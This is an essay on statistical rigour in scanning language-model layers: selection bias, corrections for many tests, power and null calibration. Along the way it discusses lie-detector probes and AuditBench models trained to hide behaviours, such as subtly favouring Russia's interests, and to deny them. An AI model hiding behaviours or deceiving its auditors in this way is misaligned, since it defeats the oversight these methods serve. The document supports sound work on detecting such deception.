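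An estimate can also be unbiased without being significant. If 20 new prompt pairs give an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations at the chosen layer, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.77. This includes zero, so there may be no effect.

### Fixing the layer beforehand

The remedy that takes the least compute is to choose the layer without looking at the data, since this needs no sweep. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, reads only six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. In a 32-layer model, these are layers 10, 13, 18, 21, 26 and 29. The same rule works for a model of any size.

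Fixing the layer in advance leaves all 40 pairs for measuring the effect. It can miss a narrow peak between the chosen layers, though this hardly matters if the effect is roughly constant across those layers. The choice of layer must also be independent of the test data. If an earlier paper found its peak at layer 12 on a public dataset, a researcher who tests layer 12 on that dataset is using a layer that was selected on the test data.

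### Splitting the data

If the researcher doesn't know in advance which layer to measure, they can choose it using some of the prompt pairs and measure the effect on the others. The estimate is then unbiased for the chosen layer, but measuring on 20 pairs instead of all 40 raises its standard error from 0.16 to 0.22 standard deviations.

Splitting the data also makes the choice of layer less reliable. In the case with one real effect of 0.5 among 32 independent layers, a researcher picks the right layer 57% of the time with 20 pairs, compared with 84% with all 40. The test half then needs only one uncorrected test, which detects the effect at the right layer 56% of the time. The researcher therefore finds and confirms the right layer in 32% of scans, whereas testing all 32 layers on all 40 pairs with Bonferroni's correction would detect the effect in 42%. In this example, splitting gives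 a better estimate of the effect's size but detects the effect less often. A researcher who wants both to detect and to measure an effect can run the corrected scan on all the data and report a separate estimate of size from a split, whether or not the scan is significant.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the training facts, the tokens and the instructions to be honest or deceptive. The choice among layers 20, 25 and 31 explained only 2.7% of the variance in AUROC, while the wording of the instructions explained 70.6%. They fixed the layer at 20 and searched for the best wording, so any selection bias would come mainly from the choice of wording.

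The standard wording averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. Natarajan and colleagues picked the wording with the best average on 150 held-out examples, which scored 0.721. When they instead picked the best of a set of wordings for each dataset after seeing the results, the average was 0.797. They present 0.797 as a ceiling, and their tests on synthetic data suggest that a detector could reach it if the type of deception were known in advance. Some of the extra gain is probably real, because different wordings may suit different kinds of deception. The rest is selection bias, and we can't separate the two using the results on those ten datasets.

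Reusing the selection data is sometimes safe, because the bias can work against the claim being tested. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, study a developer who picks the best of several models on a validation set, then tests whether an updated version is better still. The winner's score is too high, which tends to make the update look worse, so reuse makes false upgrades less likely. Reuse also allows more comparisons. With 256 new evaluations, the developer gets 256 comparisons by reusing the winner's old scores, but only 128 on fresh items, where both models have to run. Chen and Li prove that their test keeps the rate of false upgrades at or below 5% if the developer sets the plans for the updates without looking at the validation set. This protection does not extend to claims about how good the winner itself is.

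### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation uses the data more fully by testing on every pair once. In the invented scan, the researcher could set aside 8 of the 40 pairs, choose the best layer using the other 32, and measure the effect at that layer on the 8. Doing this for each of the five groups of 8 gives 40 test results, each measured at a layer chosen without using that pair.

If the researcher also has to train the probe, the 32 pairs need a second round of cross-validation inside the first, which is why the method is called nested. With five inner groups, choosing among 32 layers takes 800 probe fits, and scoring the selected layers takes five more. These fits take little compute when the activations are already stored. Averaging the five scores for each layer and reporting the best average would reintroduce the selection bias.

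Each of the five rounds may choose a different layer, so the final number measures how well the whole procedure of scanning the layers and using the best one works with 32 pairs to learn from. It isn't an estimate for layer 11. The difference is small if all five rounds choose layer 11 or a close neighbour, but the paper should list the five choices.

The uncertainty is also harder to calculate, because the cross-validation rounds share most of their training data. In Alve's simulated health studies, which contained no signal, confidence intervals made by resampling people's cross-validated scores wrongly excluded chance performance 10% to 17% of the time. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis gave false positives in 2.5% to 10% of studies.

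### Holding out whole templates

A random split protects only against errors that differ between the two halves. Suppose the 40 pairs are eight scenarios, each worded five ways. A random split will put versions of almost every scenario in both halves. If wording shared by the versions of one scenario happens to make layer 11 look good in the scan, it will do so again in the test.

For a similar problem, Vul and colleagues first recommended choosing voxels using some of each person's scanner runs and measuring the correlation on the others, so both steps use the same people. In their reply, they accepted that the two steps might need different people if the results are to apply more widely.

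The equivalent for language models is to choose the layer using some scenarios and measure the effect there using others. When there are few scenarios, this split makes the estimate much less precise. With four for selection and four for testing, the confidence interval is nearly twice as wide as one from all eight, and a two-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 1/8. Holding out each scenario in turn and choosing the layer using the other seven lets all eight contribute to the estimate.

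New scenarios may still have the same author, system prompt, answer format and kinds of fact as the old ones. A split within one dataset therefore estimates performance on more data of that kind, which may be a poor guide to performance on other kinds. The test data also stop being independent once the researcher looks at the score, changes the probe and tests it again.

### Published lie detectors on new data

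For lie detectors, results on more data of the same kind differ greatly from results on truly new data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt eight published linear probes for Llama 3.3 70B, made a second version of one of them for chat conversations, and added a new probe. For each probe, the researchers held out part of its training data and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on that part.

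For most probes, this rule picked a layer near the middle of the model. For two probes, it picked layers 4 and 5. To give these two an advantage, von Klinski and colleagues instead used layers 22 and 36, which worked best on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play. One of the two probes was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. An early layer may do well on held-out data of that kind only because it carries information about which instruction preceded the statement.

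The new test data come from questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. The model answers each one truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely while playing a character, such as a conspiracy theorist. A probe could separate these answers by detecting the character's system prompt, so a second version of the test puts both answers after that prompt. Another test asks for a sum in square brackets and offers two answers, a true one in the wrong brackets and a false one in the right brackets. The table gives the AUROC of five of the ten probes.

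| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | True answer breaks the format rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
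| The new probe's mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

None of these test answers were used to choose a layer, so the scores aren't biased by picking the best layer on the test data. Selection bias also can't explain the low scores. A useless probe that looked useful because of selection would score about 0.5 on new data, whereas a probe that scores 0.170 consistently ranks false answers above true ones.

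Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the older probes partly detect whether an answer follows instructions. In the training data of the first probe in the table, a true statement obeys the instruction to be honest and disobeys the instruction to be dishonest. Honesty and obedience coincide in every example, so no split of the data could have revealed the problem.

The new probe's training data include questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so the true answer is not always the obedient one. As von Klinski and colleagues say, the probe's perfect score on the format test is not very surprising, because they designed the training data for that purpose. The scores of 0.980 and 0.976 on the characters' answers are better evidence, though they may still be slightly too high, since the older probes' failures on the same answers had guided the design. On two Gemma models the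 new probe never scored below 0.900 on the characters' answers, but the characters and questions were the same. Measuring how much of its advantage carries over to new prompts would require characters and questions that played no part in designing the probe.

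## Measuring the scan's false alarms and misses on cases with known answers

Several lie detectors that did well on their own data failed on new data, and a layer scan can fail in the same way. A researcher can check for this by running the scan on data with no effect, to see how often it raises a false alarm, and on data with a planted effect, to see how often it misses the effect.

### Running the whole scan on meaningless labels

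Eklund and colleagues analysed resting brains 1,000 times per setting and counted the analyses that reported anything. A similar check for a language model could go like this:

1. For each prompt pair, toss a coin to decide which prompt to call "deceptive".
2. Run the complete scan with those labels, including any probe training, choice of settings and correction.
3. Note whether the scan reports anything.
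4. Repeat this 1,000 times and calculate the share of runs that reported something.

If the true familywise error rate is 5%, the standard error of the rate measured over 1,000 runs is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.69 percentage points, so the measured rate should fall between about 3.6% and 6.4%. With only 100 runs, the range is 0.7% to 9.3%, too wide to distinguish a true rate of 8% from one of 5%. In the invented scan, 1,000 runs with 1,000 sign flips each produce a million maps, but a laptop can calculate them from the stored differences in minutes.

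The researcher has to toss the coin once per independent unit. If they asked ten questions about each pair, one toss should set the labels for all ten. An analysis that wrongly treats the 400 differences as independent will then report an effect in far more than 5% of runs. If the researcher tosses a coin for each question instead, the null data lose the correlation within pairs, and the faulty analysis passes the test.

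Random labels can't test the sign-flip test's assumption that each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, because they make it true. The test will therefore pass even if the real differences are badly skewed. To check the effect of skew, the researcher can take several hundred real differences and subtract each cell's average, which makes the true average zero but keeps the skew. Each run then uses 40 pairs drawn at random from this pool.

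### Error rates before and after calibration

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, checked probes that read from a model's activations which of two demographic groups a sentence mentions. They scored the probes by cross-validation, repeated over five random splits of the data. To measure false alarms, they replaced the activations with random noise and ran the otherwise unchanged procedure 1,000 times in most settings. The table shows how often three versions of the test reported a signal at a nominal 5% level.

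| Test | False positives |
|---|---|
| Five splits counted as independent samples | 22–32% |
| Average of the five splits, textbook standard error | 6.7–11.0% |
| The same, with the standard error multiplied by 1.4 | 1.7–4.1% |

The first test, which Hai and Li used in an earlier version of their analysis, fails because all five splits contain the same sentences. The second fails because the probes in cross-validation share training labels, which makes the final score vary 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the textbook formula predicts. They chose the factor of 1.4 to leave some margin above 1.31.

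They also included a setting meant to fail, in which they drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, so some were repeated. Even the adjusted test gave 12% false positives. A calibration therefore holds only for the procedure and kind of data tested. Pure noise lacks the structure of real activations, so random labels on real prompts match a real scan more closely.

Hai and Li then grouped the noise tests into families of 24. Without calibration or correction, 83% to 95% of families contained at least one false positive, about the share expected if the 24 tests were independent. When they used the calibrated test together with Bonferroni's correction, at most 3% of families did.

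Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested a maximum-statistic correction on a different problem, ranking language models on benchmarks. On one benchmark, they compared every pair of 15 models in two prompt settings, for 210 comparisons. They made 200 shuffled versions of each of four benchmarks by shuffling the models' names within each question, which kept each question's difficulty unchanged. The familywise error rate was between 5.0% and 7.0%, with standard errors of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. These results are consistent with a 5% rate, but the true rate could be moderately higher. A separate simulation of 2,000 benchmarks gave stronger evidence that the correction works, with an error rate of 4.3% and a standard error of 0.5 points.

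### Other comparisons that should find nothing

Li and Ni also compared each model with itself, using one half of its prompt variants against the other half, so any winner was an error. Their method found a winner in 3.6% of splits, while a simpler method that pools the two prompt settings found one in 18.7%. A researcher scanning for deception could compare two differently worded honest instructions. If the scan reports a difference, it is responding to something other than deception.

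A task that doesn't require the behavior being measured can also serve as a control. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) developed a score for reasoning that a model does without writing it down, described in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*. They tried it on one-step arithmetic and simple factual questions, which need no multi-step reasoning, and got large scores in five of eight tests. Most components of the score correlate with reply length, and after the researchers adjusted for length, seven of the eight scores were not significantly above zero. However, each test had only 50 questions, so the adjusted score may still respond slightly to easy tasks.

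Interventions also need a control, because almost any change to the activations affects the output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) edited the activations of Llama-3.2-3B to erase a direction associated with a cue in the prompt. Erasing directions built the same way from shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The edits were of similar size, so most of the effect was not specific to the cue. In a patching scan, too, the right baseline is often the effect of a meaningless patch rather than zero. Networks with random weights provide another kind of null data.

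### Planting an effect of known size

To measure misses, the researcher randomises the labels as before and then adds an effect. Adding 0.5 standard deviations to the stored differences at layer 11 tests only the statistics. Adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs is more realistic, because later layers can amplify or cancel the effect. Repeating the scan 1,000 times at each of several effect sizes shows how its power, the probability of detecting a real effect, rises with effect size.

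The researcher also has to define what counts as finding the effect. *Measurement prediction and power analysis for fNIRS and DOT* simulates 1,000 brain imaging datasets for each combination of sample size and number of task blocks per person. It counts a success whenever any cluster is significant, even a false one away from the real effect. That definition suits a claim that an effect exists somewhere. For a claim about layer 11, only scans that identify layer 11 should count. *PRISME*, a program for measuring power in brain imaging, reports power separately for single locations, clusters, large networks and the whole brain.

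Testing a method on planted effects can reveal faults that don't show up on null data. Li and Ni simulated pairs of models in which one model was better in the first prompt setting and the other in the second. Their method detected 68.3% of these reversals and reported no winner for the rest. The pooled method wrongly reported an overall winner for 64.6% of them. Yet when all the simulated models were equal, both methods had error rates close to 5%.

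The most realistic test uses a model trained to hide a known behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI agent questions a model, with or without extra tools, and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right for models with the milder training against confessing.

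| How the model learned the behaviour | Conversation only | With tools that use the model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| From example conversations | 33.5% | 34.4% |

In models with stronger training against confessing, these tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. A miss rate measured on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore not predict the miss rate on another. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops on its own, so a scan would miss real behaviours more often than planted ones. Their figures measure misses but not false alarms, because one correct guess in ten counts as a success. A researcher who validates a scan this way should also run it on models without the behaviour to measure false alarms.

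### How many prompt pairs a scan needs

A formula gives a good first estimate of the sample size. To detect an average difference of d standard deviations, a paired test needs about

n = ((z_α + z_β)/d)² + z_α²/2

independent pairs. Here z_α is the normal cut-off for significance, and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80%. The cut-off is 1.96 for a single two-sided test at the 5% level and 3.95 with Bonferroni's correction for 640 cells. The second term allows for having to estimate the standard deviation. The middle column below assumes that the layers at each position form four blocks of eight identical results, so that the maximum statistic has to correct for only 80 distinct results.

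| True effect, in standard deviations | One cell chosen in advance | 640 cells, maximum statistic | 640 cells, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 pairs | 79 pairs | 100 pairs |
| 0.3 | 90 pairs | 207 pairs | 263 pairs |
| 0.2 | 199 pairs | 459 pairs | 582 pairs |

The 40 pairs in the invented scan are thus enough for one planned test of a medium effect, but not for a search of the whole grid, because Bonferroni's correction roughly triples the number of pairs needed. Enlarging the grid from 640 cells to 64,000 would raise the number needed for a medium effect only from 100 to about 146. The size of the effect matters much more, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

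### Low power in brain imaging

*Cluster failure* measured only false positives. Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2020), in *Cluster failure or power failure?*, measured how often cluster tests miss real effects. For each of five tasks, they treated the results from all 480 to 493 people as the truth, then tested samples of those people. The cluster test detected medium effects (0.5 standard deviations) less than 20% of the time, about a third as often as an uncorrected test. Inaccurate formulas didn't cause these misses, because it was a permutation test. Threshold-free cluster enhancement roughly doubled the detection rate.

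A later study, *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* (Noble, Mejia and colleagues, 2022), happens to match the invented scan in sample size and effect size. It compared the strength of connections between brain regions during tasks and rest. The table shows how often each method detected a medium effect with 40 people.

| Method | Error rate controlled | Power |
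|---|---|---|
| Single connections | Familywise | 3% |
| Clusters | Familywise | 53% |
| Threshold-free cluster enhancement | Familywise | 62% |
| Single connections | False discovery | 80% |

In the invented scan, Bonferroni's correction detects such an effect 14% of the time. The 3% in the brain data is lower because those data contain almost 36,000 connections. The 80% is unlikely to carry over to a scan with few real effects, because control of the false discovery rate becomes more lenient as real effects become more common, and 87% of connections in the full brain dataset differed significantly between task and rest. With 60 real effects among 640 cells, control of the false discovery rate found 28, or 47%. The cluster figures are also generous because they count every real connection in a significant cluster as detected, although a cluster test doesn't establish an effect at any particular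 connection.

Noble and colleagues also ran a single test of the whole brain, and it detected a difference every time, even with 40 people. An auditor who doesn't need to know where the difference is should consider this kind of test.

Low power can also make a widespread effect look localised. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* found that the average power to detect weak, diffuse effects stayed below 9% even with 150 people, yet some significant result usually appeared. Similarly, in the invented scan with 60 real effects, Bonferroni's correction finds about eight, and a reader might conclude that the other 52 cells contain no effect.

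### When a safety audit finds nothing

Suppose an auditor scans a model with 40 prompt pairs and no cell passes Bonferroni's threshold. The scan would detect a real difference of 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time, and one of 0.98 standard deviations 95% of the time. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations means the probe gives the deceptive prompt the higher score in 80% of pairs. The scan could therefore easily miss a cell that separates honest from deceptive prompts quite well.

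Once the data are in, the auditor can state the largest effect that the scan could have missed. As Li and Ni do for their model rankings, the auditor calculates confidence intervals that hold for all the comparisons at once:

1. Subtract each cell's average from its 40 differences.
2. Find c, the maximum statistic's 5% threshold, by flipping the signs of these centred differences.
3. Give each cell an interval of its original average plus or minus c standard errors.

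If c is 4.4, a cell with a measured difference of 0.2 standard deviations has an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. If 0.9 is the highest upper limit in the map, the auditor can report with about 95% confidence that no cell has an average difference above 0.9 standard deviations in the deceptive direction. The scan does not rule out smaller differences, so whether this result is reassuring depends on the smallest effect that would matter, which the auditor should decide before the scan. Li and Ni similarly write that "A refusal is not evidence of a tie" when their method cannot rank models.

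A trace that appears in only some replies is especially easy to miss. Hai and Li's probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 when every sentence named a demographic group, but only 0.67 to 0.73 when 30% of sentences did. They calculate that no probe could exceed 0.755 in the 30% case. With fewer such sentences and a small sample, the score can be indistinguishable from chance. Hai and Li recommend calling such a result "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

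The same applies to deception. If a perfectly readable trace appears in 10% of deceptive replies and the other deceptive replies look honest, the best possible AUROC is 0.55. For n test replies, half of them deceptive, a useless probe's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), or 0.033 for 300 replies. With 300 replies, a single one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the trace about 44% of the time, but only about 1% of the time after Bonferroni correction for 640 cells.

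These calculations assume that the method can read the trace. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a measure that gave a lower value for a known signal than for a random direction, so a low value was no evidence that a signal was absent. An auditor should therefore plant an effect at the layers and positions where the scan found nothing. The prompts must also give the model a reason to deceive, since otherwise there may be no trace to find.

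### Weighing false alarms against misses

The usual 5% limit on false alarms is a convention, and an auditor may have good reason to relax it. The table compares three ways to scan 1,000 hypothetical models, 50 of which hide deceptive behaviour. In each of those 50, the behaviour produces a difference of 0.5 standard deviations at one of 640 independent cells.

| Scan | Deceptive models in which it finds the right cell, of 50 | False alarms among the other 950 |
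|---|---|---|
| 40 pairs, familywise error rate 5% | 7 | 48 |
| 40 pairs, familywise error rate 50% | 19 | 475 |
| 100 pairs, familywise error rate 5% | 40 | 48 |

Relaxing the limit to 50% finds 12 more deceptive models and adds about 36 false alarms for each additional one found. That is worthwhile if missing a deceptive model is more than 36 times as bad as investigating a harmless one, which may well be true of a model that millions of people will use. But collecting more prompt pairs helps far more than relaxing the limit.

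False alarms can also cause misses when they distract investigators. One tool in AuditBench adds a vector to the model's activations to make it more honest. The altered models often claimed misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigating agents followed these false leads. Agents with this tool identified the real behaviour in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% for agents that could only talk to the model.

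### Exploring leniently and confirming strictly

False alarms matter less if a second test on new prompts removes most of them. The first scan can then use a lenient threshold to find candidates, and only the second test has to control the error rate. This works especially well for activation patching, where every cell requires another run of the model for each pair of prompts.

Scanning 640 cells on 80 pairs takes 51,200 patched runs, and with Bonferroni's correction it detects a medium effect at one cell about 62% of the time. The researcher could instead scan 40 pairs, keep the 33 or so cells with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, and test only those on 200 new pairs, correcting for 33 tests. This takes about 32,200 runs and detects the effect about 87% of the time. The familywise error rate stays at or below 5% because the researcher chose the cells without using the new pairs.

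However, the two-stage plan needs 240 pairs, so it is a poor choice when pairs are scarce. With the original 80 split into two sets of 40, it would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. A corrected scan of all the pairs also detects more than the two-stage plan when the researcher can read every cell from stored activations with little compute.

The second stage counts as confirmation only if the researcher settles the analysis before seeing its results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) studies how supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example responses, changes a model internally. An early draft presented a pilot experiment as causal evidence, but the researchers later found four defects in the pilot. Before running the corrected experiment, they recorded how they would match control features and which 4,816 held-out prompts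 they would use. They also agreed to call the result "mixed" unless the outcome was the same for three different numbers of features.

They had also checked the experiment's power. They originally planned to compare the model's most important features before and after fine-tuning, but the two sets shared about 94% of their features, which left little to compare, so they switched to the features that differed. The final result was mixed.

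## A published layer sweep examined step by step

In August 2026, a researcher published a search of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers, for information about demographic groups. The researcher scanned the attention heads for representations that match how those groups answer opinion surveys, and separately patched each layer to see where the group named in a prompt affects the model's answer. They corrected both scans for the size of the search and reported what failed, so readers can check which claims the evidence supports.

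### Comparing the model's distances with the survey's

The survey data cover 1,494 questions that the Pew Research Center put to Americans. Each group combines two attributes, for example Democrats aged 30 to 49. The groups come from six pairs of attributes: age and party, education and income, religion and party, race and party, race and ideology, and race and religion. Each pair has between 18 and 33 groups.

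For every two groups of the same type, the researcher calculated how far apart their survey answers are, averaged over up to 300 questions. The researcher then gave the model short descriptions of each group in four wordings and calculated how far apart each head's activations are for the same two groups. A head's fidelity is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances. It is 1 if both sets put the pairs of groups in the same order, from most to least alike, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

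The measure comes from brain imaging, where it is called representational similarity analysis. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend rank correlations because distances in a brain region may not grow in proportion to those in a model. They also warn that explaining some of the variance in a brain region is "a very low bar", since many models will do so.

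The 18 groups for age and party give 153 distances, which aren't independent because each group contributes to 17 of them. The researcher therefore shuffled whole groups rather than single distances. This tests only these particular groups. To generalise to new ones, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) resample the groups with replacement and leave out any distance between a group and its own copy (*Statistical inference on representational geometries*).

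### The best of 1,024 heads

Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 tests per type. The researcher corrected for the search with the maximum statistic, using 2,000 shuffles of the group labels. Across the shuffles, the maximum averaged between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the type, and its 95th percentile ranged from 0.34 to 0.46. With the real labels, the maximum was at least 0.49 for every type, so every type passed.

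The maxima still overestimate fidelity. For age and party, the best head scored 0.74. When the researcher chose the head using half of the groups and scored it on the other half, the median score was 0.63. Choosing it on three wordings and scoring it on the fourth gave 0.59. The drop to 0.59 probably overstates the selection bias, because a score from one wording is noisier than one from the average of four. The drop to 0.63 may understate it, because the two halves can contain Democrats of different ages.

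The heads also had to score higher than the residual stream, which has only one reading per layer and therefore far fewer chances to score well by luck. To make the comparison fair, the researcher added 1,024 random projections of the residual stream, each with as many dimensions as a head. The table shows fidelity on held-out wordings, with the winner chosen by a slightly stricter rule.

| Type | Best head | Best residual layer | Best random projection |
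|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Religion and party | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Race and party | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Race and ideology | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Race and religion | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The heads lead in every row, so the number of candidates can't explain their advantage. For education and income, though, the lead is small enough to be due to chance.

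### A head that recurs across types

Head 16 in layer 11 kept appearing among the ten best heads for different types. The researcher then chose that head and tested it in all six types, and its fidelity ranged from 0.33 to 0.67. Each test used 1,000 shuffles and gave a p-value below 0.001. The researcher describes all six results as surviving the Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads.

They can't have done so with that many shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, about 20 times the corrected threshold. The head would appear to pass if the program reported a p-value of zero, which is the error Phipson and Smyth warn about.

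The thresholds from the maximum statistic give a better check, because they account for the head having been noticed in the same maps. In five types the head scores at least 0.47, above the highest of the six thresholds, 0.46. The score of 0.47, for race and ideology, passes only narrowly, because the thresholds come from a slightly smaller set of groups, on which scores can shift by about 0.04. For race and religion the head scores 0.33, below the lowest threshold, so the evidence supports a head that works for five of the six types.

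That result doesn't make this head special. In the two types with the highest fidelity, between 84% and 92% of all heads score above 0.3. When the researcher repeatedly split the groups in half and chose the best head again, head 16 in layer 11 was chosen 87 of 200 times for religion and party. For race and religion, no head was chosen more than 22 times.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) trained a probe on every attention head of three models, including an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, to predict how liberal or conservative 552 US politicians are. The best heads were mainly in the middle layers, and one of the best in Mistral was head 1 in layer 16. The newer study found a similar depth but a different head, although the two studies measured different things in different versions of the model.

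High fidelity also doesn't mean that the head contains a group's opinion on a given question. A probe on this head came 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers did, but a baseline that averaged other groups' real answers to the same question came closer still. The probe's rankings of groups on single questions had correlations between −0.05 and 0.07 with the real rankings, while a perfect reading would have reached at least 0.81.

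### Groups that share words

Two groups of Democrats are likely to be close together in the survey, because party affects opinions, and also in almost any representation of text, because their descriptions share a word. Shuffling the labels destroys this pattern in the survey distances, so the test compares the real map with shuffled maps that lack it.

Ecologists call this procedure the Mantel test. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated two unrelated variables that each varied gradually across a landscape. With 50 sites and the most gradual variation they tried, the test, run at a nominal 5% level, found a relationship in 25% to 40% of simulations. With 200 sites, the rate rose to as much as 55%.

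The researcher controlled for shared words by measuring how similar the descriptions are with a small sentence-comparison model and removing that part of the correlation. For head 16 in layer 11, fidelity stayed between 0.35 and 0.59 in five types. It fell most for education and income, from 0.67 to 0.35, and ended at 0.23 for race and religion, with a p-value of 0.056. Shared wording therefore explains some of the fidelity but probably not most of it. The p-values are less trustworthy, because Guillot and Rousset found that removing a third set of distances this way leaves nearly all of the test's bias in place.

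A stricter shuffle would exchange whole attribute values, for instance swapping "Democrat" and "Republican" in every age group at once. Groups that share a party would still share one afterward.

### The same map in a second model family

The researcher repeated the head scan on Qwen3-8B-Base and on two models made by training it further to simulate people. Five of the six types passed the maximum-statistic correction in all three models, with p-values of 0.0025 or less. The sixth type, race and religion, failed in all three. It was also weak in Mistral, where its best head scored 0.45 with one wording and 0.16 with another.

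The three models share most of their training, so they count as one replication, not three. They were also compared using the same survey and prompts. The ordering of the types and the advantage of heads over the residual stream both recurred. A head with high fidelity across types also recurred, but in layer 33, so the location did not replicate.

### Patching all 32 layers

To test whether the model uses this information, the researcher chose 12 pairs of groups for each type and, for each pair, the 20 questions on which the two groups' real answers differ most. The model read a prompt about one group. At the token that identifies the group, the researcher replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer with those from a prompt about the other group. The effect is how much closer the predicted answers move to the other group's real answers, relative to making the same replacement in a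 randomly chosen layer.

This gives 240 items per type, but only 12 pairs. The table shows p-values corrected for the search over 32 layers, first with items as the independent units and then with pairs. The last column shows uncorrected p-values for layer 11 tested alone.

| Type | Best layer by items | p, 240 items | Best layer by pairs | p, 12 pairs | p, layer 11 only, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
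| Race and ideology | 11 | 0.0005 | 11 | 0.066 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 1 | 0.0005 | 8 | 0.122 | 0.27 |
| Age and party | 15 | 0.015 | 14 | 0.266 | 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 8 | 0.036 | 8 | 0.210 | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 9 | 0.14 | 15 | 0.822 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 14 | 0.18 | 4 | 0.524 | 0.11 |

Four types pass when the test treats items as independent, but none pass when it treats pairs as the independent units. The p-value of 0.0005 in the first two rows is the smallest that 2,000 sign flips can give, so it doesn't show which of the two effects is stronger.

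For race and ideology at layer 11, the t statistic falls from 4.55 when the units are items to 3.22 when they are pairs. The average effect is the same, so the standard error must be 1.41 times as large and the variance twice as large. With 20 questions per pair, a correlation of only about 0.05 between questions from the same pair would cause this increase. Having fewer units also makes large t statistics more common by chance.

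The researcher treats the analysis by pairs as the main one, which is the right choice for a claim about groups. Even 12 may overstate the number of independent pairs. There are only 18 age and party groups, so 12 pairs must use some groups more than once.

### Why layer 11 passes when tested alone

For race and ideology, layer 11's t statistic of 3.22 has a p-value of 0.066 in one column and 0.0020 in another. Layer 11 reaches at least 3.22 in 8 of the 4,096 sign patterns, which gives 0.0020. At least one of the 32 layers reaches that value in about 270 of the patterns, which gives 0.066. The smaller p-value is valid only if the researcher chose layer 11 beforehand.

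The researcher chose layer 11 from the scan of heads, which involved no patching, so chance errors in the patching results can't have influenced the choice. Race and ideology also wasn't among the three types in the first patching experiments. The researcher tested layers 1 and 11 in all six types, which makes 12 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042. The result passes, and it would still pass as a two-sided test, with a p-value of 0.0039.

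The result would not pass in every reasonable family, because it passes only if the family has 25 tests or fewer. An earlier round of patching at layer 11 and nearby settings involved 24 tests, and including them would lower the threshold to about 0.0014, too low for the result to pass. The reader has to decide whether the earlier round belongs in the family.

Bonferroni's correction for the full sweep would give a p-value of 0.063, slightly below the 0.066 from the maximum statistic. This can happen only if sign flips produce a t of 3.22 more often at some other layers than at layer 11. Converting each layer's result to a p-value before taking the best one would correct for this difference, but the sweep would probably still have fallen short of significance, given the Bonferroni value of 0.063.

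### What the control does and doesn't rule out

The random layer used as a control can itself be one that matters, which makes the other layers' effects look smaller. Every layer is also compared with the same control run, so a chance error in that run shifts all 32 results together. The researcher repeated the tests by pairs, comparing each layer's effect with zero instead of with the control. No conclusion changed, and the p-value for race and ideology at layer 11 went from 0.0020 to 0.0022.

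Neither comparison shows that the effect depends on which group's activations the researcher inserted. Activations from an unrelated group might also have moved the answers towards the survey. The layer 11 result needs a control for this, but the researcher ran that kind of control only for a different result, in which patching head 16 alone moved the answers for race and religion in the wrong direction in all 12 pairs. In that control, activations with shuffled dimensions disturbed the output twice as much but pushed it in no consistent direction, so disruption alone didn't cause the harm.

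The effect is also small. It is 42% of what replacing the whole identity in the prompt achieves for race and ideology, or about 0.007 on a scale where the model's average error is 0.37.

### When the largest effect fails

In three types, the layer with the largest average shift was not one that passed, even with items as the units:

- For religion and party, layers 11 and 12 moved the answers most, but only layer 8 passed.
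- For race and religion, the shifts at layers 7 and 10 were 0.0030 and 0.0026, and both failed. Layer 1 passed with a shift of 0.0010.
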